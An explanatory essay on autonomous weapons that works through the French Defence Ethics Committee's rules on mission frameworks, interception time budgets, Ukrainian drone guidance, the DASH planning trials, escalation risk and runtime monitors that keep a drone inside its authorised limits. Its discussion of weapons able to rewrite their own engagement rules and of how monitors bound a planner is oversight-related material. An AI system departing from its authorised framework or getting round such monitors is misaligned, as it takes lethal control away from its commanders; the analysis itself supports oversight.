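# Autonomous weapons in urgent situations: fast adaptation, departure from military doctrine, and validation by command

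## The question, and what doctrine and an employment framework are

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Warships have carried such weapons for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones search for their targets, and a commander limits in advance where, when and against what they may fire. An emergency can arise that those limits do not cover.

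In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to attack air-defence radars. It is allowed to attack only inside a box 10 km across, between 02:00 and 04:00. At 03:00 its sensors detect a rocket launcher 3 km outside the box. The launcher's crew is about to fire on friendly troops. The drone could reach and destroy the launcher, but nobody has authorised that attack.

Paragraph 117 of the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) notes that a weapon that can adapt to an urgent situation gives its users a tactical advantage but also risks deviating from doctrine. The committee wants someone to manage that risk, so its guideline G7 requires that the chain of command (the line of officers through whom authority and responsibility pass) be alerted and explicitly validate any new framework for using the weapon. Whether that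 is a good answer depends largely on what "doctrine" and "framework" mean, and the two are easy to confuse.

### The committee and its opinion

The French armed forces minister, Florence Parly, set up the committee on 10 January 2020 and asked it the same day for an opinion on "autonomous lethal weapon systems". The minister appoints its eighteen members, who in 2021 included two retired army generals, a neurologist, a historian, an engineer from the national aerospace laboratory and the head of a mutual bank.

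France already had a position on the most extreme weapons. It had started the international debate on them in 2013, and in April 2019 Parly promised that "Terminator" would not march in the Bastille Day parade. This position did not settle how much autonomy the French forces could accept in less extreme weapons, while hypersonic missiles and drone swarms were cutting the time available for a decision. The committee asked how the forces could keep their superiority without losing their values, and what part humans should keep in war.

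The 2021 opinion is advice. When it came out, the ministry called it independent and said that the minister would comment once the ministry's departments had absorbed it, as the trade publication ActuIA reported. The minister had still not approved it in July 2021, according to Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*. The opinion has since become more influential. In a parliamentary debate in July 2026, the rapporteur, Pierre Pribetich, told fellow deputies that it was the basis for the government's doctrine on "killer robots" (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026). The resolution they were debating cited the opinion for its central distinction between two classes of weapon. Lecoq (2026), in *Amendement n° AE9*, proposed deleting that passage as a likely source of confusion, but nobody moved the amendment. The opinion's guidelines are still not law,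 and they bind a French officer only so far as the ministry or the command has written them into regulations, doctrine or orders.

### From doctrine down to one mission

Doctrine is the set of principles by which an armed force intends to fight. Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says it has three elements: a theory of what leads to victory, the authority that makes members of the force take it seriously, and a culture, or shared idea of who they are. Officers have to follow doctrine but also judge how it applies to each situation, so nobody can simply program it into a drone.

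The committee also uses "doctrine" in a narrower sense. Before a weapon enters service, its "employment doctrine" determines how it fits into the chain of command, who has which role and how the forces keep it ready. Paragraph 117 does not specify which kind of doctrine an adapting weapon might deviate from, but the committee probably had both in mind.

Rules of engagement are orders stating when, where, against whom and how troops may use force in a given operation. They combine military needs, political wishes and legal limits, and military lawyers usually draft them. Soldiers often carry a simplified version on a card. Vestner suggests that rules for a machine could set a geographical zone, a list of permitted tasks or a time check, and could require the system to flag unexpected events. Rules of engagement can also withhold authority from the commander on the spot, who then has to refer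 the decision to a superior. In the launcher example, the officer who receives the drone's alert may therefore not be entitled to approve the attack.

Orders, the instructions a superior gives a subordinate, rank below the rules of engagement. In the French system, each operation order also states who is responsible for opening fire in that theatre and on that mission. Vestner expects formal orders to become irrelevant for controlling machines, since programmed parameters and an operator's inputs will serve the same function.

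The *employment framework* is the committee's name for limits of this kind. Under guideline G6, the command should define one for every mission, covering the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement. In the English text, the framework "transposes" doctrine. The French original, the Comité d’éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie dans les systèmes d’armes létaux* (2021), has *en déclinaison de la doctrine*, which is closer to "working doctrine out for the case at hand". G6 also prohibits anyone from operating the weapon without a framework, and the weapon must never have the capacity to depart from its framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Because this rule covers capacity, it applies to designers as well as users, and a drone that could leave its permitted area on its own breaks G6 even if it never does.

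For the drone, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What it could contain on the night |
|---|---|
| Doctrine | Suppress enemy air defences early; protect friendly troops from enemy rockets; keep a commander answerable for every attack |
| Rules of engagement | In this operation, forces may attack air-defence radars and rocket launchers, away from listed civilian sites |
| Operation order | Tonight this unit attacks radars in one sector, and its commander answers for opening fire |
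| Employment framework | This drone attacks air-defence radars only, inside the 10 km box, from 02:00 to 04:00, away from the listed sites |

Each row narrows the options left open by the row above. Doctrine covers a whole way of fighting. The rules of engagement limit that to certain targets in one operation, the order to one sector on one night, and the framework to one machine for two hours.

An attack on the launcher would violate the framework in two ways, since the launcher is outside the box and is not a radar. It would not violate the rules of engagement in the table, and doctrine supports it. So a machine can depart from its framework while doing what doctrine recommends. The reverse can also happen. Suppose the drone finds a radar inside the box at 03:00, mounted on a building that civilians also use, and nobody has put that building on the list. Attacking the radar would fully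 comply with the framework, but a competent officer applying doctrine might well call off the attack.

This makes paragraph 117 a little odd. The committee identifies a risk of deviating from doctrine but manages it by controlling changes to the framework. This is practical, because software can check coordinates and hours, whereas applying a principle takes judgement. But an officer may write a framework that doesn't follow doctrine faithfully, even if it is later validated, and a weapon that strictly obeys that framework will then deviate from doctrine too.

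There are also some changes that a commander cannot approve on the night. The committee's guideline G18 lets the command modify an assigned mission but requires a regulated technical and operational process to change a weapon's *field of employment*, roughly the range of uses for which it has been qualified. Moving the box 3 km would ordinarily count as a change of mission. Sending the drone after a rocket launcher would change its field of employment if engineers had tested its target recognition only on radars, and quick approval from headquarters would not make the recognition reliable.

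### Partially autonomous and fully autonomous weapons

The deputies borrowed a distinction based on what a weapon's software can do to the framework. A *partially autonomous lethal weapon system* (PALWS) is a weapon to which commanders can assign critical tasks such as identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. They do so after assessing the situation, on their own responsibility, and within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report.

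A *lethal autonomous weapon system*, or LAWS, is one that its makers have programmed to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond the framework. It can compute a decision and act on it without a human commander assessing the situation. The French abbreviations are SALIA for the permitted class and SALA for the refused one. The I and A in SALIA stand for "integrating autonomy", so the English version added the word "partially".

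Simple automated weapons fall outside both classes. The committee's examples are an underwater mine that detects a warship and a proximity fuze on a missile, each of which has one sensor and one reaction. The boundary between automated weapons and PALWS is unclear. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* (War on the Rocks, 2021), a committee member counts some air-defence systems as merely automated because they always react to the same stimulus in the same way. Yet the committee uses Phalanx, a ship's defence system that detects, classifies and engages without human intervention, as its example when discussing who would answer for an accident with a PALWS. The drone is easier to classify, since it has to search a changing area and choose among the radars it finds. The same member lists the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition (a weapon that waits in the air for a target),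 among existing weapons that could count as PALWS.

The upper border, between PALWS and LAWS, is the important one. Two drones might be assigned the same box for the same two hours. If only a message from the command can change the first drone's box, that drone is a PALWS. If the second drone's software may widen its box whenever it computes a high enough value for a target outside, that drone is a LAWS. This is true even on a night when no launcher appears and both drones fly the same route. The committee therefore asks for technical devices, certification or design features to maintain the distinction, rather than relying on users' good behaviour, though it concedes that commanders might accept an override in exceptional cases.

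The committee warns that describing a machine as "changing its own rules" can mislead. People wrote the software's rules, including any rule that lets the machine set other rules aside. If the second drone widens its box, it does so because a programmer made that possible and an officer launched it anyway. People remain responsible in either case; the committee says that a thing cannot bear any responsibility.

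France refuses LAWS because, in the committee's view, they would break the chain of command, conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to dispose of its armed forces, give no assurance of respect for the laws of war, and violate military ethics. In *War on the Rocks*, the committee member raises the objection that France has renounced something nobody ever wanted and so made the realistic weapons respectable. The member calls this objection legitimate, but replies that the committee aimed at clearer thinking, that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a PALWS can still be unethical.

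This account of motives is believable, but it does not answer the objection. The French joint doctrine centre describes a fully autonomous system as one with no subordination to the chain of command, which nobody could control or switch off. A military that renounces such a system gives up little, so nearly all the real restraint has to come from the conditions on PALWS. G6 and G7 are the ones that apply during a mission.

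Some French deputies think those conditions are already loosening. In the July 2026 debate, Aurélien Saintoul complained of a "problematic" shift in the committee's later opinion on military AI, which the rapporteur dated to 14 January 2025. *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, on Vie publique, recommends technology that lets the command and its delegates vary the level of automation of certain functions as they see fit. Pribetich saw continuity with 2021 and seems to be right about the definitions, because officers, not the machine, still set the level of automation. But Saintoul has a point about practice, because a framework restrains officers less if they can easily stretch it.

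### Broader definitions, and the human "loop"

Outside France, "autonomous" usually covers far more weapons. In 2012, the US Department of Defense defined autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by a human operator (quoted in French in The Conversation's *Systèmes d’armes létales autonomes*). They do not have to be able to rewrite rules. The drone meets this definition even while it stays inside its box, because it selects the radar.

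The International Committee of the Red Cross also takes a wide view of what counts as an autonomous weapon. In Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), an interview from the November 2026 talks in Geneva, its weapons expert Laurent Gisel counts anti-personnel mines as an old form of autonomous weapon and says that some ships' missile defences have been autonomous for decades. Gisel is more worried by weapons that search for targets, such as a loitering munition that hunts for a radar and may dive on one standing on infrastructure that civilians also use. This example is very close to the drone. The Red Cross wants to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

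Whether autonomous weapons already exist depends on the definition. The French committee treated LAWS as a medium-term possibility. Gisel told reporters in August 2026 that autonomous weapons were already in use on battlefields, according to Boursorama's *Des machines "imprévisibles" qui décident de tuer*. Using "autonomous weapon system" for the wide meaning and LAWS for the narrow French one avoids confusion.

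A third vocabulary describes the human's role when a weapon fires. The philosopher Vincent Müller sets it out in *Τι είναι τα «δολοφονικά ρομπότ»;* (2026), an interview with the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each target before the strike. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person can only cancel. With the human *out of the loop*, the system finds, targets and destroys without human intervention. Müller notes that approving every shot is unrealistic for a ship under missile attack, where there may be time for a veto at most.

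These terms do not correspond to the French classes. The drone could fly in any of the three ways and remain a PALWS, so long as it could not change its own framework. The joint doctrine centre's description of a "semi-autonomous" system allows planned radio silence for stealth, but requires strict compliance with the last framework received if the link fails by accident. A drone that is out of contact can alert nobody and receive no new framework, so under the committee's rules it must keep looking for radars, which leaves the troops exposed to the launcher.

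## What makes a situation urgent and what speed is worth

Suppose the launcher's crew will fire five minutes after the drone first detects it. The drone flies at 50 m/s and needs one minute to cover the 3 km, so it can save the troops only if headquarters approves the attack within four minutes. If approval takes ten minutes, the crew will already have fired and will probably be driving away.

A situation is *urgent* when the value of acting falls sharply within the time a normal decision takes. Urgency therefore depends on how quickly people decide as well as on the enemy. The launcher is an emergency for a headquarters that usually needs fifteen minutes to decide, but fairly routine for one that needs one minute. A faster decision is worth the difference in value between acting at the earlier moment and acting at the later one. For the troops, cutting the approval time from fifteen minutes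 to three is worth a great deal, but cutting it from fifteen to eight or from three to one is worth almost nothing.

A defender has only seconds to fire at an incoming missile before firing becomes useless. With a fleeting target, such as the missile's launcher, there are minutes to act, which is enough time to look at the images and call a superior, provided the superior answers. When a battle plan goes wrong, the staff may have hours to change it. For example, if an enemy strike closes a runway at noon and the aircraft based there have to attack at six, the staff has time to find another base, fuel and escorts, but every hour it spends planning leaves the crews an hour less to prepare.

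### The time budget

For an incoming weapon, the time available for a decision follows from a short sum:

time left to decide = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ speed − tracking time − firing time

The detection range is the distance at which the defender's sensors first pick up the weapon. The minimum intercept range is the closest distance at which the defender can still stop it. Tracking time is how long the sensors take to identify the object and determine where it is heading, and firing time is how long the interceptor takes to launch and reach the target.

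Suppose a missile flying at 0.68 km/s, about twice the speed of sound, appears on radar at 25 km. If the minimum intercept range is 2 km, the missile covers the 23 km to that point in about 34 s. Tracking and firing take 20 s, which leaves about 14 s. Now suppose a drone flying at 0.05 km/s is seen at 10 km, and the minimum intercept range is 1 km. The drone takes 180 s to cover the 9 km, which leaves 160 s after the same 20 s for tracking and firing.

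The 14 s available against the missile shrinks by about 1.5 s for every kilometre of detection range lost, and a ship that first detects the missile at 15 km has no time left. If the missile flies at three times the speed of sound, detection at 25 km leaves less than 3 s. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack of this kind on a US destroyer passing a Chinese-held reef. The ship's Aegis weapon system could fire by itself, but the crew has set it to wait for an operator's permission because this is a peacetime mission. When the alarm sounds, the ship has less than five seconds, and the missiles hit.

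Slow weapons can create the same emergency if enough of them arrive at once. An operator who has 160 s to respond and needs 10 s to approve each interception has plenty of time to deal with one drone. If 20 arrive together, the operator can approve only 16 interceptions, and four drones get through.

| Weapon (illustrative ranges, 20 s for tracking and firing) | Speed | Time left to decide | Approvals one operator can give |
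|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, seen at 25 km, 2 km minimum | 0.68 km/s | 14 s | 1 |
| Propeller drone, seen at 10 km, 1 km minimum | 0.05 km/s | 160 s | 16 |
| Jet drone, same ranges | 0.14 km/s (500 km/h) | 45 s | 4 |
| Faster jet drone, same ranges | 0.17 km/s (600 km/h) | 34 s | 3 |

The drone speeds in the table are realistic. Russia's propeller-driven Geran-2 reaches about 185 km/h, and its jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 reach about 500 and 600 km/h, according to Kiến Thức's *Nga, Ukraine chạy đua phát triển UAV "cảm tử" phản lực*, a Vietnamese news report. The fastest drone in the table is a little over three times as fast as the slowest, but the operator's capacity falls from 16 to 3 because tracking and firing take as long for a fast drone as for a slow one.

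Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones at Ukraine between January and October 2026, about 190 a day, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, Censor.NET's summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian site Texty.org.ua. Launches of jet drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began to shoot down fewer drones. The journalists blame Ukraine's leaders for not foreseeing the jet drones, and manufacturers still have to build interceptors that can catch them, so slow approvals do not seem to have been the cause.

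A defender can add operators, but 20 of the faster jet drones would require seven operators, who would have to avoid approving the same target twice. One operator could also approve a whole group at once, but would hardly look at any single drone. The designers of Ukraine's Octopus interceptor meant it to find and destroy incoming drones without anyone approving each interception. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that in a mass attack, requiring those approvals can lead to more civilian and military deaths than using a supervised weapon that fires within fractions of a second under preset rules.

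In the 20-drone example, a commander has to weigh the damage that waiting for approvals lets the four remaining drones do against the mistakes that sixteen ten-second checks would catch, such as firing on a friendly aircraft. US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Where the authorities have closed the sky to civil traffic and friendly aircraft keep away, the checks will catch very little, and The Cipher Brief's argument seems right. US policy makes an exception for this sort of defence. The answer could be different over a busy airport.

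### When the machine cannot ask

The time budget applies only when somebody can answer. A faster reply from headquarters doesn't help a drone that has lost its radio link, even if the launcher's crew would wait an hour before firing.

Radio links between drones and their operators often fail in Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, conducted dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone makers for its March 2025 report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to the report, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which drown out the operator's signal within about 200–300 m. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. A drone flying at 50 m/s crosses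 300 m in six seconds, but the pilot needs the link during those seconds to steer it onto the target.

Machine guidance deals with this by moving the human decision earlier. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies by video to the area, finds a target and locks on to it. The onboard computer then tracks that point in the camera image and steers the drone into the target, with or without a link. If jamming starts before the pilot has found a target, a cruise mode can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

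CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the hit rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. It calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, though its ranges allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. According to the same interviews, highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% by hand. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from the software making up for average pilots' lack of skill, and only the rest from overcoming jamming. The term "hit" is also used loosely and can include striking a tank somewhere other than its weakest point.

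Reports from individual units are less impressive. RBC-Ukraine reported that in trials of a guidance module by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the first ten launches all hit their targets. But a pilot in a brigade that later bought the module said that roughly half of its first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The company claims that the module produces two to four times as many hits and adds about 10% to the cost, but Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. Units may also give the module slightly too much credit. Ukraine rewards confirmed kills with points that units can spend on equipment, and a kill with a guided drone earns an extra point, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*.

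The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but its existence is hard to doubt. A pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said that a strike on what looked like a tank 20 km away would have been impossible without the guidance. Ukrainian units have also adopted it quickly. According to Axe's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in the spring of 2026 on fixed-wing drones, which hunt supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front.

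These weapons are still far from choosing their own missions. With one Ukrainian drone (DroneXL, 2026), a human operator finds the target and designates it from up to 1,000 m away, and the drone then completes the strike even if the link fails completely. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from route planning to attack by itself, though target recognition and navigation aids are routine in Ukraine. Russia's V2U has come closest. The same paper later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is difficult to reconcile with the first claim, so the V2U's abilities remain unclear.

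The Ukrainian results are weak evidence of how the drone that meets the launcher would perform. When a guided drone loses its link after lock-on, it continues toward a target that a person has already approved. The drone in the example has permission to attack radars but has found a launcher. A high hit rate after lock-on shows that software can steer, but doesn't measure how well it would choose among targets that nobody has approved. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* raises this concern about long flights, where an error over 200 km might turn a drone into a threat to friendly troops or civilians.

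Some drones keep the operator in contact through a trailing optical fibre, which leaves no radio link to jam. They now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Fibre for a 30 km flight can cost nearly $1,000, according to UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement*, which cites the Financial Times. Defence Matters, by comparison, puts the price of a whole drone with machine guidance at 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450. Ukraine's defence industry association also says that more than half of the cables break in some models, according to *NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*. Even so, the National Guard's choice shows that jamming doesn't automatically justify a more autonomous weapon, since a better link can sometimes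 solve the problem.

### Machine-made battle plans: the DASH trials

When a staff has only minutes or hours to act, much of the delay comes from working out what to do. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to test whether software could shorten this delay. Software teams built tools for the trials, taking about two weeks in the first two. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, then worked through simulated problems, making the decisions themselves with proposals from the software.

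In the first trial, a US and Canadian staff ran one scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with the tools. With the tools, decisions came seven times faster, with three times as many valid solutions and about as many errors as people make, according to Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, since the staff had already worked on a similar problem before using the tools.

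The July trial, DASH 2, tested only how to choose the best available weapon for a known target. A battle manager said this took about ten minutes without help, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. According to the official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as people did, and were about as accurate.

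Published speed-ups for DASH 2 range from sixteenfold to 400-fold. The larger figure comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), which compares the time taken per plan. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, or one every 320 s, and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or one every 0.8 s. A commander carries out only one plan, so the 400-fold figure overstates the tools' advantage.

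Major General Robert Claude, who gave those numbers, also said that some of the machines' plans were not viable. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a tired officer could easily miss them. One of the battle managers told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. At one company, only about 70% of the recommendations were valid, though a single fix to the algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

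A large number of options can help or hinder a battle manager. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At 10 seconds per option, reviewing the solutions to one problem would take 50 minutes. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager could look at only the top few, but then the quality of the ranking matters much more than the number of options.

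In DASH 3, held in September, people and machines produced complete courses of action. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met the same standard, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force observed no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output).

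Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, gave them about 20 pages to read beforehand and put them under time pressure. One participant, with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% result had prepared the data for its tool by adjusting every spreadsheet and translating the narrative documents. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

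The design has two more problems. The 97% comes from the best of several tools, while the 48% covers people in general, so the comparison favours the machines. The simulation also did not fully include weather, which people added by hand as events such as airfield closures. Weather had caused the subtle error cited from DASH 2, so DASH 3 was probably a weak test of whether the developers had fixed it.

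The human score of 48% may therefore reflect the task as much as the human planners. But real emergencies also confront people with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so the trial resembled the situations in which speed matters most. The results justify further tests with real data, but not yet acting on a machine's plan without reading it.

Later trials have combined several tools. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking said in May 2026 that it could complete five or six in that time with the software. The Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes scenarios similar to the launcher problem, in which the rules of engagement changed during the run, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

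Even a modest version of the DASH 2 result would matter for the launcher. A crew that needs ten minutes to match a weapon to a target misses the four-minute limit. If a tool proposes a match in ten seconds, the crew has nearly all of the four minutes left to check it and find the officer who can approve it.

### The case for machine speed, and the danger of escalation

Some advocates think this is not enough. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief bases its argument on the OODA loop, a common military model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to do so faster than the enemy. Software can make the first two steps almost instant, but as long as a person makes the decision, human speed limits the whole cycle. An enemy that lets the machine decide as well will be faster by orders of magnitude, and a side that keeps human review to protect against error may lose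 because of the delay.

The article applies this only to certain decisions in certain environments, and its evidence comes from computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. A defender who has a human review each repair may now finish after the attack.

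US policy requires human judgement over the use of force. Montgomery argues that this requirement rests on outdated assumptions about how much time people have and how well they judge. Crews in tense peacetime confrontations are especially likely to misjudge. A machine could improve both a ship's self-defence and its compliance with the duty to spare civilians, but only if the crew can predict what the machine will do and trace why it did it.

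The case for speed is strong when a ship will be destroyed in 14 s unless it responds. It weakens as the deadline lengthens, because a faster enemy only matters if its speed makes a slower reply useless. A headquarters planning tomorrow's attack loses little by reviewing the plan tonight, even if the enemy's software planned its own attack in a second. Computer security is also a lower-risk place to start, as The Cipher Brief's article recognises. An administrator can usually reverse a bad repair, whereas a strike is irreversible.

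Delay can be valuable in a crisis. It gives information time to arrive, tempers time to cool and governments time to talk, which may remove the reason to shoot. In the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* (2026), Ved Shinde retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. In an altered version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the American ships blockading Cuba carry autonomous weapons that fire automatically at any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. If Soviet leaders believed this, they might hold back, since they would be responsible for starting a war. But they might think the Americans were bluffing, or a technical fault might start the shooting.

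A cargo ship sighted 30 km away and travelling at 28 km/h takes more than an hour to arrive, so the blockade is not urgent in the way a missile attack is. The automatic weapons Horowitz describes would be used to make a threat credible by removing the chance that someone relents. This also makes them dangerous, because a government in a crisis may badly want someone to relent.

Speed adds to the danger when both sides have automated their weapons. If one side's machine fires, rightly or wrongly, the other side cannot tell whether a person ordered the shot, and its own machine fires back within seconds. By the time leaders on both sides learn of it, the two sides have exchanged fire, and each has a reason to think the other began it. Horowitz's example is a thought experiment and Montgomery's destroyer is fiction, so neither shows how likely such a chain of events is. But Montgomery, who wants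 faster weapons, warns that a single accidental shot from a US warship in the South China Sea could signal an attack to China.

The case for machine speed is best for shooting down missiles and much worse for attacking the forces that launch them, because a mistake there does more harm. If a ship's defences fire by mistake at empty sky, they waste an interceptor and alarm neighbouring countries. If they fire at an aircraft, or if a weapon strikes back at the place a missile seemed to come from, people die and the other government has to respond. Destroying the rocket launcher would kill its crew. In a war already under way, the enemy would hardly see that as an escalation, but in a standoff where nobody had yet fired, it would be the first shot.

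## What a machine can change for itself during a mission

To save the troops, the drone that has found the rocket launcher would have to do something its commander did not plan. Adaptation means any change a machine makes to its plan, task or rules during a mission, and how serious it is depends on what changes. Flying around a storm and attacking a new kind of target are both adaptations, but only attacking the new target needs an officer's approval.

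### Four levels of adaptation

| Level | What changes | On the drone's mission | Approval under the committee's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | Route, timing, order of attacks | Flies around an anti-aircraft gun inside the box | None beyond the original framework |
| Switching mode | Which approved behaviour is running | Stops hunting radars and films the launcher | A commander's, before take-off |
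| New task | Target, area, or the machine that does the job | Attacks the launcher, or sends another drone to do it | The chain of command's, before the machine acts |
| Learning | The rules by which the software recognises or chooses targets | Starts to class the launcher's truck as a radar | Unclear, because G9 leaves the conditions open |

Guideline G5 of the Defence Ethics Committee allows only the chain of command to change the targets of a mission in progress, so whether a drone may replan its attack depends on how the mission framework defines the targets. If the framework lists "air-defence radars", the drone can attack the northern radar before the southern one, but if it names only the southern radar, the drone may not attack the northern one because that would change the target. A commander who writes a broad framework therefore permits a lot of adaptation in advance.

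When a machine can switch between approved modes, much of the risk depends on the condition for switching. If the rule is "film any launcher you detect", mistaking a lorry for a launcher does little damage. "Attack any launcher that is about to fire" requires the software to work out what the crew intends, which is much harder than detecting the vehicle.

Attacking the launcher would be a new task, and so would assigning the attack to another machine. Under G8, a partially autonomous weapon should not be able to assign another one a mission that departs from the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it. Without this rule, a drone confined to one area could get around that limit by sending another drone. But G8 does not specify which machine's initial framework counts. If the second drone already has permission to attack launchers in that area, the handover departs from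 the first drone's framework but not the second's. On a cautious reading, an officer still has to approve the handover.

Learning is different because it can change the framework's effect without changing its wording. Suppose the drone's software adjusts itself in flight and begins to class launcher trucks as radars. The framework still limits attacks to radars, but the drone will now attack any launcher truck it finds inside the box.

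### How software keeps a plan inside limits

A common way to control a machine whose plans nobody can fully verify is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first devised for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it has three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple controller that can bring the system to a safe state, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. On the drone, they could work like this:

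1. The planner proposes a route and a target.
2. The monitor, a separate program, compares the proposal with the framework. It checks that the route stays in the box, that the strike will land before 04:00, that the target type is on the list and that no listed civilian site is too close.
3. If the proposal passes every check, the drone carries it out. If it fails one, the fallback takes over, and the drone turns back and circles without attacking while it alerts the command.

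The planner can be as complex as its designers want because the monitor restricts what it may do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this arrangement because testing before deployment cannot cover every situation a learned system will encounter.

The monitor has to predict violations before they happen. At 50 m/s, banked at 45 degrees, the drone turns in a circle with a radius of v² ÷ (g × tan 45°), or about 255 m. If it is flying straight at the edge of the box, it must start turning at least 255 m before the edge, so a monitor that acts only when the drone crosses the edge is five seconds too late. The same applies to time limits. If the permitted hours end at 04:00, a 20-second dive that begins at 03:59:50 hits 10 seconds after the limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies this idea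 to whole missions by testing whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a smoother version on a modified F-16 fighter in September 2024. Their software simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's present position and speed. It works out the smallest margin, *h*, that this turn would leave to any limit, and then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

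command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the software steps in. Far from any limit, *h* is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies freely. At the limit, *h* is zero and λ is one, so the backup manoeuvre takes over completely.

In 14 tests over five flights, a pilot tried to break the limits, which included a boundary on the map, a floor of 18,700 ft and a ceiling of 22,700 ft. The aircraft never broke the area or altitude limits, but it exceeded its acceleration limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the software's model of them.

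The guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model, which also left out the wind. If the drone's monitor ignored wind too, a 15 m/s wind blowing towards the edge of the box would carry the drone more than 100 m outside, even if it began its turn at 255 m. Designers can add a margin for this. The F-16 software supervised a human pilot, but it works the same way when a machine issues the commands. The result is therefore good evidence that software can keep an autonomous aircraft inside a box, though it is not evidence about the choice of targets.

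A weapon's fallback is also harder to choose than an aircraft's. The committee suggests aborting and returning to base, or self-destructing if the link to command fails, with the fallback adapted to the weapon's speed and surroundings. Self-destruction is dangerous over a town, though it may be sensible over open sea. All of these fallbacks leave the troops in front of the launcher no better off than if the weapon had done nothing.

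### Limits a machine can check and standards it can only estimate

The monitor can check the box and the hours exactly, because each check compares numbers. It can also confirm that "radar" is on the list of target types, but it relies on the recognition software to identify an object as a radar, and that software can be wrong.

Other requirements cannot be written as exact comparisons. A commander may have to decide whether a crew intends to fire, or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military advantage. No sensor measures either of these, but software can use the angle of the launch tubes to estimate the chance that a crew is preparing to fire, or heat and the time of day to estimate the number of people in a building. Nobody knows the right answer at that moment, so the estimates cannot be checked against it.

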